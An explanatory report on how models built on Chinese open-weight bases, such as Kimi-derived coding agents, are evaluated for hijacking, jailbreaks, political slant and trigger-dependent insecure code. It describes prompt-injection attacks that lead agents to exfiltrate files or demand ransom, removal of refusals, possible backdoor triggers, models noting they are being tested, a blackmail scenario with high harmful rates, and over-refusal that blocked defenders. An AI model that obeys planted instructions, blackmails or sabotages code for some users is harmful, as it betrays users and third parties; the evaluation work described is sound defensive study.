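# Trustworthiness evaluations of models built on open-weight bases: what they measure and whether post-training reduces the risk

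## What is a model built on an open-weight base, and what might it inherit?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. Many companies now take such a model, train it further and sell the result under their own name. Makers of coding agents, which are programs that write and run software on a user's instructions, often do this. Cursor built its Composer models on models from the Kimi family, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI publishes. Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, also used Kimi models as the base for its SWE series.

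The model a company downloads is the *starting model*, and what the company makes from it is a *derivative*. Companies usually make derivatives by training the starting model further, but they can also merge two models, compress one, or train a new model on an older one's outputs (distillation).

A *trustworthiness evaluation* tests how a model behaves towards its users and third parties, rather than how capable it is. Derivatives raise a particular problem because the company selling the product did only the last part of the training. The developer that did the rest may have had different aims, worked under different laws and published little about its data. Behaviour learned in that earlier training may remain in the product.

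### From weights to a coding agent

A language model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes fully open-source models, which come with their code and training data, from models that are only open-weight. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, as Composer 2's starting model. No single parameter determines what the model will write about Taiwan, so a company that wants to know has to ask it questions and read the answers.

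Developers produce weights in stages. In *pretraining*, they feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Most of a model's core knowledge comes from this stage. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Pretraining alone produces a text predictor. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, because documents with one question often contain several.

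*Post-training* turns the predictor into something a customer can use. The developer typically starts by collecting examples of good responses and training the model to produce similar ones. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of attempt that scored well more likely. Models also learn to refuse requests mostly during post-training, either because the examples include refusals, such as politely declining to help with a poisoning, or because the scoring rewards them. A model's *refusal rate* is the share of a given set of requests that it refuses, and *over-refusal* is refusing legitimate requests.

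A model by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that supplies instructions, tools and files and carries out the model's actions. Composer 2's harness lets it read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase and the web. The harness can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do, so Cognition argues that a coding agent's trustworthiness needs testing in the harness where it writes code.

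Cursor's account of Composer 2 describes how the company built the model on an open-weight base, Kimi K2.5. The team compared candidate bases on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, their coding knowledge, their ability to keep track of a program's state, and how efficiently they would run. All of these criteria measure skill or efficiency. The team then trained Kimi K2.5 further on text prediction, using mostly code, followed by a short imitation phase on coding tasks. Finally, it used reinforcement learning inside a copy of Cursor's harness, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. When the model picked up bad habits, such as leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, the team sometimes added a reward to discourage them.

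So Cursor corrected habits that its staff could see and that would annoy a programmer. This kind of training provides little signal for correcting a habit that never appears in a coding task and that nobody scores. Such a habit might survive unchanged, or it might shift as a side effect, for better or worse.

The reward in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) makes the same point in one line:

R = S − λₑC

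S is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, C is the cost of the attempt, and λₑ sets how heavily cost counts at effort level *e* (users can ask for more or less effort). An attempt that solves the task with a hidden security flaw earns the same reward as one that solves it safely at equal cost, unless whatever determines S checks for the flaw. A company can add such checks or train separately for trustworthiness, and Cognition wrote that it had done the latter for SWE-1.7. Someone has to choose to make these corrections, though, because more training does not make them automatically.

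### What "base" means, and which products come from which models

In research usage, a *base model* is a model after pretraining and before any post-training. Companies use the term more loosely for whatever model they started from, which may already have had extensive post-training. Cognition calls Kimi K3 the base model of SWE-2, but says in the same post that K3 "had already undergone extensive RL [reinforcement learning] for agentic coding". Moonshot had trained a separate expert model for each combination of subject area and effort level, then distilled the experts into one. Kimi K2.5 was also not a base model in the research sense. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, traces it to an earlier model, Kimi-K2-Base. Moonshot trained that model on about 15 trillion further tokens (fragments of text and images) and added two modes, one that answers at once and one that reasons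 first.

A derivative therefore usually starts from a model with settled behaviour, which already answers some questions, declines others and has its own manner. It also starts with much of its ability. On Cognition's coding test FrontierCode 1.1 Main, Kimi K3 scored 44.2% and SWE-2, which Cognition built on it, scored 50.0%. Cognition's training added 5.8 points, so most of the ability was already in the base model. Other behaviour probably carried over too.

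A model inherits behavior from another model only through that model's weights or through training on its outputs. The configuration file of Kimi K2.7-Code specifies an architecture from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, but a buyer cannot tell from a shared architecture whether the model behaves like DeepSeek's.

| Derivative | Company | Released | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Cursor | March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) |
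| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | later in 2026 | Kimi K2.5 |
| SWE-1.7 | Cognition | July 2026 | Kimi K2.7 |
| SWE-2 | Cognition | September 2026 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| SWE-2.1 | Cognition | November 2026 | Kimi K3 |

A derivative can follow its base model within weeks. Moonshot released K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Cognition announced SWE-2, a model built on K3, eight weeks later. Developers often disclose little about the further training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

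Sellers do not always tell customers which base model a product uses. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) covers an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees said that the Chinese origin of Cursor's Composer 2 became public only after an outside developer identified it. Cursor's technical report does name Kimi K2.5. Cursor told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", but gave no timetable. Companies outside coding also use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts.

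### Four things a derivative could inherit

Evaluators of these models look mainly for four problems, each of which would hurt different people: political censorship and slant, different standards for which requests to refuse, weak resistance to attack, and behaviour that depends on who the user is.

Political slant is the most familiar worry. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold the state's official values, so a Chinese developer has reason to train a model that evades certain subjects or gives the government's account of them. A student who asks a homework assistant about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and gets two bland sentences is worse informed and cannot easily tell why, since the assistant carries a local company's name. Political topics come up less often in a coding agent's work, but it does write sample articles for news sites, lists of countries for sign-up forms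 and word filters for forums. The CNAS (2026) report on Chinese AI, from a Washington think tank, argues that adoption embeds Communist Party ideology in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This seems right about the mechanism, because the effect of training persists without further orders. Only tests can show how much of that effect remains after another company trains the model further.

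When a model complies with a harmful request, the people at risk are mostly third parties who never see the conversation, such as dissidents tracked with a tool it built. In one surveillance scenario that Cognition reported, Kimi K2.7 carried out the request in all eight attempts, while SWE-1.7 declined in all eight. At a hearing before the U.S. Congress (2025), Representative Haley Stevens summarised testimony by Jack Clark of Anthropic that DeepSeek's R1 model answered questions about biological weapons "with minimal refusal", even when the malicious purpose was plain. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it would be useful for someone else to run the same test.

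More refusal is not always better, however. When intruders broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, closed AI tools blocked the company's own forensic work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the source of this account, advocates for open models, but the over-refusal problem it describes is real. A derivative that refuses less than its American competitors could be worse for the public but more useful to a security team.

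Weak resistance to attack covers two situations. In a *jailbreak*, the user words a forbidden request so that the model complies anyway, and the harm again falls on outsiders. In *agent hijacking*, the user is the victim. Somebody hides instructions in a web page or a bug report, and the agent reads them while working and follows them instead of doing the user's task. An agent with Composer 2's tools could then copy passwords out of a project's files or delete the files. Casper and colleagues point out that both open and closed models can be jailbroken, so any difference between them is one of degree. A risk particular to derivatives is that an attacker can download the starting model and practise attacks on it for as long as they like, unobserved. Whether an attack that works on the starting model also works on the derivative depends on how much the later training changed.

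Behaviour that depends on who the user is would be the hardest of the four for a customer to notice. Suppose a model writes weaker code when the prompt mentions a Tibetan charity than when it mentions a bakery. This harms the charity and everyone whose records are in its database. The charity sees only its own code, which runs, and the flaw shows up only when somebody gives the model the same task under several names and compares the results. The name is then a *trigger*, a word or circumstance that changes the model's behaviour although it should be irrelevant to the task. Such a pattern could arise by accident from associations in the training text, or somebody could have trained it in on purpose, making it a *backdoor*. Casper and colleagues warn that when many people modify and redistribute open-weight models, it is easier for a single actor to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to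 establish who is accountable.

These four may differ in how easily further training can change them. Refusals seem easy to change. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can undo any model's safeguards, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee on China, puts the cost of removing them from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A well-meaning company should likewise be able to train in better refusals. Knowledge and associations from pretraining are harder to remove, so a slant learned from pretraining data may well outlast one learned from a few thousand examples of evading questions.

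### Risks in the weights and risks in the hosting

Some of the best-known complaints about Chinese AI are about hosted services and have little to do with model weights. DeepSeek stores user data in mainland China, according to its own policy, and a 2025 report by the Select Committee on China called its website and app a channel for gathering intelligence on Americans (Tech Policy Press, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). That risk exists because users send their prompts to DeepSeek's servers, so a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines avoids it. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the House committees accept that doing so substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

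Customers of a derivative model still send their prompts to whoever runs it. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University told Tech Policy Press that American commercial models also take in users' data, and that their makers do not say how they use it. Customers therefore have reason to ask any provider how it uses their data, whatever the origin of its model.

A company that runs a downloaded model in-house doesn't get any filters that the original host placed around it, such as those blocking political topics or dangerous requests, so the model can behave differently from the website of the same name. The original developer also can't replace weights that thousands of companies have already copied. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version for everyone. But a flaw that Moonshot fixes in its next Kimi model remains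 in every derivative of the last one until the derivative's own maker addresses it.

Running the model on a different server doesn't remove any of the four inherited behaviours, and the two sides disagree about these. Cognition says the risks "aren't inherent to open models" and that careful post-training can substantially reduce them. Critics, including the House committees, reply that a renamed model still carries the original's training and behaviour, so the origin of the weights is still a reason to distrust it.

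## How are these risks measured in the open-weight models themselves?

Whether further training makes a derivative more trustworthy depends partly on how its starting model behaved. Much of the public evidence on how these starting models behave comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since 2025 CAISI has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It measures how easily outsiders can hijack an agent running on the model, how often the model carries out harmful requests, whether a jailbreak gets round its refusals, and how closely its answers follow the Chinese government's line. The results are mostly rates, so they depend on what the evaluators asked and what they counted as a failure.

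### Agent hijacking

Hijacking is possible because an agent receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the material it works on, such as an email, as a single input. The model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains how to test for hijacking. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank. The agent gets an ordinary task from its user, and the evaluators plant a malicious instruction in the material it will read. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the week's meetings, while one calendar entry tells the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. If the agent carries out the planted task, the evaluators count it as hijacked. The *attack success rate*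 is the share of runs in which the agent is hijacked. Evaluators can check the simulated workspace to see whether the files were sent, so this measure requires less interpretation than most.

The rate depends on the quality of the attacks as well as on the model. CAISI first tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, against the attacks that came with AgentDojo, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote attacks for that particular model, developing them on some user tasks and measuring them on others. The success rate rose to 81%. A low success rate for old, public attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

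Repetition also matters, because a model's output varies from run to run. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try is independent, an attack that works one time in ten will succeed at least once in 25 tries about 93% of the time. When CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times, the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each try, the rate after 25 tries would have been almost 100%. Some attacks must therefore have almost never worked, even when repeated.

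An average attack success rate across tasks also may not show how much damage a hijacked agent would do. In the mildest of CAISI's five tasks, the agent sends a harmless email to an untrusted address. In the most harmful, it emails out the user's five largest files, deletes the originals and demands a ransom. An agent that can be hijacked only into sending the harmless email could have the same average as one that can be hijacked only into the ransom task, so CAISI recommends also looking at the success rate for each task.

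In its recent assessments, CAISI has used a private test called HijackEval, in which agents work with invented emails, calendars and documents. CAISI first tries 31 public attacks on a separate set of scenarios, then uses the best one for each combination of model, malicious task and type of material in the final test. This imitates an attacker who has practised, and it prevents an attack from looking strong because of luck in the final test. CAISI also runs an automated system that keeps devising new attacks against a given model, and records how the best success rate so far grows with the number of attacks tried.

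People can find attacks that automated systems miss. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. Participants succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks tended to transfer from more robust models to weaker ones, but not the other way around.

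This last result matters for derivatives because an attacker can practise on the downloadable starting model. These attacks will probably work on the derivative if later training has weakened it, but many may fail if that training has made it more robust. However, a derivative shares far more with its starting model than two competitors' models share with each other, so attacks may carry over more easily than they did in the contest.

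### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

To test refusals, evaluators send a model requests that it should decline and count how many it carries out. CAISI's cyberattack test has 30 single-message requests on subjects such as sabotage and evading security software. Every request states a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Without one, it would often be unclear whether the model should refuse, because network defenders and attackers ask many of the same technical questions.

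Another language model, called a *judge model*, usually scores the answers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), judge models decided whether each answer was "fully compliant", and CAISI reported the share that was. Partly helpful answers do not count as fully compliant, so a compliance rate of 20% does not imply a refusal rate of 80%. The number of requests also limits precision. With 30 requests, one answer changes the result by more than three percentage points, and a model that complied with none of them could still comply with up to about one in ten similar requests.

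To test resistance to jailbreaks, evaluators send the same requests again, wrapped in text designed to get around the refusal. CAISI tries 30 publicly known jailbreaks and reports the most effective one for each model. It also checks how many relevant key terms the answer contains, because a jailbroken model may comply but give a useless answer. With GLM-5.2, the most effective jailbreak tended to make answers to malicious cyber requests less detailed.

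Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away or edit them out of the parameters (abliteration), so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easy these models are to misuse. This caveat matters less for a derivative whose maker keeps the new weights private. Its customers can only send it prompts, so the maker can use jailbreak tests to help judge how well the refusals will hold up.

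For longer tasks, CAISI counted how many messages passed, up to a maximum of 300, before the model or its safeguards stopped the work. In each of the ten tasks, an agent tried to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The tasks were not framed as overtly malicious, and a security team might want this kind of help, so a model that never refuses them has not necessarily made a mistake.

Evaluators also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A typical test question is how to "kill" a frozen computer program. *CSSBench* (2026), a Chinese-language safety test for small models, warns that translated English questions are a poor test of over-refusal in Chinese, where many borderline requests involve indirect political discussion or euphemisms that people invented to get past online censors.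 Many audits don't measure over-refusal in Chinese. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), for example, tests 21 open-weight models on four sets of questions, all in English, and cautions that models such as Qwen and DeepSeek may behave differently in their native language.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) measured how often Kimi K3, the model on which Cognition built SWE-2, refused unsafe and harmless prompts. Without an outside filter, the model refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4% of harmless ones, which looks like a reasonable balance. Through Moonshot's own service, it appeared to refuse most of the harmless prompts because a filter blocked them and returned nothing. Evaluators therefore have to find out whether the model or a filter around it did the refusing. The audit is one person's work, and its appendix gives different figures for this test, so the exact percentages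 need checking.

Judge models also make mistakes. Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's transcripts and concluded that the model had stated in all of them that it was in a test. One judge model found such a statement in 93 of the transcripts and another in 73. Both judges worked from shortened transcripts and missed statements that Agarwal found in the full text. If the audit had relied on the weaker judge alone, its result would have been 27 points too low.

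### Political censorship

Political censorship is harder to score, since a slanted answer can be fluent, polite and mostly accurate. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The evaluators looked for inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) promotes.

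In its later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI gave the result as a "CCP alignment score": the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question from the set. In symbols,

score = (100 / N) × Σ (mᵢ / nᵢ)

where *N* is the number of questions, *nᵢ* is the number of talking points listed for question *i*, and *mᵢ* is the number that the model's answer goes along with. If the list for a question about Taiwan has four talking points and the answer repeats one, that question contributes 25%.

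Two models can get the same score but behave very differently. One might repeat a quarter of the talking points on every subject, while another might repeat all of them on a quarter of the subjects and answer the rest without them. A company that wants to correct the slant would have to treat these cases differently, and it would need the results for each question to know which one it had.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation matched misleading talking points in 2 to 3% of their answers. Their developers presumably did not train them to support the Chinese government, so the figure probably reflects claims that are common in ordinary text, plus some scoring errors. This makes it a rough baseline for the Chinese models' results, and a more suitable target than zero.

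Counting talking points also misses some censorship, because a model that evades a subject repeats none of them. Some researchers count refusals instead. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares ten models, including Kimi K2.6, and uses one fixed judge model to decide whether each response satisfies the request. It counts a block by the hosting platform as a refusal, so its figures may overstate how often the models themselves refuse.

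Political refusals can occur in nonpolitical work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6, accessed through its native service, refused six questions about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Refusals were rare, with 18 in 23,736 attempts (0.08%) by models from Chinese providers in the final results and none by non-Chinese models.

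A rate of 0.08% on company reports and Kimi K2 Thinking's score of 26% on questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese, can both be correct. The finance questions measure how often an analyst would run into the problem, while the political questions measure how strong the slant is when a conversation turns to Chinese politics. A company choosing a model for bookkeeping might reasonably care more about the first number, and a publisher more about the second.

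### Results for DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

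A ratio like this does not show how often an agent fails. A twelvefold difference could mean a failure rate of 6%, which a careful company might manage with other safeguards, or 60%, depending on whether the lower rate is 0.5% or 5%. Daily Security Review gives absolute rates for one set of tests in the same evaluation, in which agents on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and agents on the leading American model never did. At a rate of 48%, an agent that reads mail from strangers would be unsafe without further protection.

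DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. On political questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to TechRepublic, 5% of V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese matched these narratives. The English figure is only slightly above the American baseline. TechRepublic also reports that the weights ran locally, which suggests that the slant is in the model itself and could carry over to models built on it.

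Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the family that Cursor and Cognition have built on. It compared the model's political answers in four languages with those of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese aligned with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528's, but its answers in English aligned with only 7%, and those in Spanish and Arabic with very few. CAISI had added questions and talking points since the DeepSeek evaluation, so the 26% is not comparable with V3.1's 12%.

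Because the difference between languages is this large, testing only in English can miss problems in the Chinese answers. An American company could ask its derivative a hundred political questions in English, find little wrong, and sell it to a customer who serves Chinese speakers in Vancouver or Singapore. Further training in English might also improve the English answers while leaving the Chinese ones largely unchanged.

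CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, completed in July 2026, had more mixed results. No public attack hijacked an agent running on the model. The model also appeared to resist CAISI's automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American models. It refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak, but never refused during the ten longer tasks that involved building attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested.

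CAISI ran the American models (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5) with the filters that the public gets. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added filters, as they would run for someone who had just downloaded them. This fairly compares what users would face, but it is a poor comparison of how well the developers trained the models, because some of the American models' refusals may have come from a filter. The maker of a derivative model could also close part of the gap by adding filters, without changing any weights.

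The published government results on Kimi K3's safeguards concern cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting to develop attacks or break into simulated systems. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The assessment did not measure hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship, so it does not show how K3, the starting model of SWE-2, compares on those.

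Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was no better at refusing and much more capable. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of the cyber tasks and that the testers did not need a jailbreak. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run. A failure to refuse matters more when the model can complete the attack, so a company that builds on each new Kimi release has more risk to reduce each time, even if the refusal rate stays the same.

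The table below sets out the main results for each model. The gaps make it hard to follow any one risk over time.

| Model | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests | Political alignment with the CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 12 times the rate of leading US models | Answered 94% with a jailbreak | About 26% in Chinese (later question set) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts in one set of tests | Less secure than R1-0528 | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (earlier question set) |
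| Kimi K2 Thinking | No result | No result | 7% in English, about 26% in Chinese (later question set) |
| GLM-5.2 | No successes for public attacks | Refused most malicious cyber requests, but no longer attack tasks | No result |
| Kimi K3 | No result | Attempted cyberattack tasks | No result |

### How much does "Chinese model" predict?

These results give some support to people who distrust Chinese models as a group. DeepSeek's models did far worse than the American ones on hijacking and jailbreaks, and automated hijacking attacks succeeded sooner even against GLM-5.2 than against the closed American models. Country of origin is therefore somewhat informative to a buyer who knows nothing else about a model.

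However, the buyer nearly always knows more, and Chinese models differ widely. In a CAISI test designed to find the most effective public hijacking attack against each model, GLM-5.2 withstood every attack. Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in one language and close to normal in another. Newer versions are not always safer. Of the three DeepSeek models in the 2025 evaluation, V3.1 was the most capable, but the older R1-0528 was the most secure.

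A model can also do well on one risk and badly on another, so a single trustworthiness score would hide differences that matter to a buyer. R1-0528, the most secure of those three, was also the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested by the end of 2025. In Agarwal's audit, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best score of four models on a set of 313 prompts that measures resistance to jailbreaks. It scored 0.032, where lower is safer, compared with 0.048 for Kimi K3, 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in a fictional scenario designed to elicit blackmail, DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved harmfully in 98% of runs, GPT-4o in 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Kimi K3's rate ranged from 4% to 26%, depending on the host and settings.

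Nationality also correlates with openness in these comparisons. Most of the Chinese models are open-weight and most of the American ones are closed, so a difference between the groups could come from either. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* reports its results by origin twice because Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, is both Chinese and open-weight. It groups Qwen2.5-7B with the open-weight models in one version and with the Chinese models in the other. Comparing Chinese open-weight models with American open-weight models such as gpt-oss would help separate the two explanations.

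A useful test for a company choosing a starting model would therefore evaluate the exact version the company plans to use, in the languages its customers speak. It would also have to check whether the model writes worse code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive group, which none of the tests above measure.

### Can a government fairly score a rival's models?

CAISI is part of a government that regards China as a competitor in AI, and its political superiors have used its results in that competition. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" and wrote that there was no evidence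 of backdoors, spyware or data theft.

CAISI found that outsiders could easily turn agents running on DeepSeek's models against their users, which can happen even when a model's developer has no bad intentions. It did not report a backdoor or spyware in the models, so Hartford's point about backdoors does not answer its main findings.

A more serious objection concerns the choice of topics. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and to look for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. NIST's description of these duties includes no matching search for American slant in American models. A test built from a list of Chinese talking points detects only those talking points, so a model that repeated the US government's account of a disputed event would lose no marks. Evaluators also have to decide which claims are misleading, which may be easy for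 the Tiananmen killings but is harder for a territorial dispute on which historians disagree.

*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), a study by Chinese researchers, uses a test with five categories of risk, one of which is "violation of values". It gives models credit for rejecting risky queries and offering "positive guidance". If such a category includes criticism of the government, as China's rules on official values suggest it might, a Chinese evaluator could give a model credit for the same refusal that an American evaluator would call censorship.

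This objection is much weaker for hijacking, because whether an agent sent a password to a stranger does not depend on anyone's political views. An evaluator could still bias the result by attacking some models harder than others, but choosing the most effective attack for each model, as CAISI does, reduces that risk.

Others can partly check CAISI's work for bias by rerunning its tests. CAISI published its improvements to AgentDojo, and anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek's or Moonshot's weights, which is impossible with a closed model, and put their own questions to them. But HijackEval and CAISI's lists of cyber and biology requests are private, for good reasons: developers could train their models to pass a published test, and the requests themselves might help someone do harm. Outsiders therefore have to trust CAISI's account of what it asked and how it marked the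 answers.

CAISI's later conduct gives some reason for that trust. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) stated that it had committed to its capability tests in advance rather than selecting them by their results. It also found that V4 Pro cost less to use than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven tests, a result that Lutnick is unlikely to have wanted. The favourable findings on GLM-5.2 also support that trust. None of this settles whether the political questions were fair. CAISI would need to publish at least a sample of those questions, with the talking points it looked for, so that people who disagree with its choices could score the same answers by their own criteria.

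## Does a model write weaker code for some users than for others?

Two American companies, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen, tested whether models write weaker code for certain users and reported that some Chinese models do. Both companies sell security services, so they may gain business when buyers worry about insecure software. Two researchers outside those companies tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and found no noticeable difference. Chance can easily produce or hide a difference of the size CrowdStrike reported, so the reliability of each result depends heavily on how many answers the team collected and what it compared them with.

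### The paired design

In a *paired design*, an evaluator gives a model the same programming task, such as writing a login page, with and without an irrelevant detail, such as that the customer is a Tibetan charity. The evaluator repeats this with many tasks and compares the share of answers that contain a serious vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit:

effect = p(trigger) − p(control)

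If the detail has no influence, the two shares should differ only by chance. Both shares have to be measured on the same tasks, because some tasks offer many more opportunities for mistakes than others. For example, a payment page can leak card numbers, while a program that sorts a list has little to leak.

The control prompt needs as much thought as the trigger. Adding "for a charity in Tibet" makes the prompt longer, mentions a charity, names a place that rarely appears in code, and touches on Chinese politics. If the control mentions no customer, any of these could explain a difference in the code's security. If it mentions a charity in Bhutan, the main difference between the two prompts is politics. Even small edits can change the security of the code. *The Language of Security* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one grammatical part at a time from a set of coding prompts. The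 part removed and its position in the prompt significantly affected how often open models wrote insecure code.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a paired test of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's app or website could not affect the answers. The testers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases, web development and cryptography. Every prompt began with "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and the testers added a kind of customer, a place or group, or both. The customers included banks, hospitals and 13 named organisations. The places and groups included the USA, Taiwan, Tibet, Uyghurs, the Islamic State and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

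This gave 121 versions of the prompt, including one with nothing added. CrowdStrike sent each task five times in each version, so it collected 250 answers per version and 30,250 per model.

A judge model scored the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. If its errors are equally common with and without a trigger, they mostly make a real difference look smaller. But generated code often mentions the customer, and the judge might give code a worse score if a comment contains "Uyghur". Removing such names before scoring would rule this out.

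R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt contained no trigger, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of "almost 50%" and wrote in its summary that politically sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by "up to 50%". Both figures are relative; the absolute increase was 8.2 percentage points, which is 43% of the 19% baseline.

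CrowdStrike wrote that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but its post gives a vulnerability rate for only one trigger, the Tibetan control system. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, assumed that the unpublished rates were lower because he suspected the company had picked a particularly bad case.

Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes an earlier report on the same research, published by the Washington Post in September 2025. According to the report, 22.8% of DeepSeek's answers to requests for an industrial control system contained flaws, compared with 42.1% when the Islamic State would be running the system.

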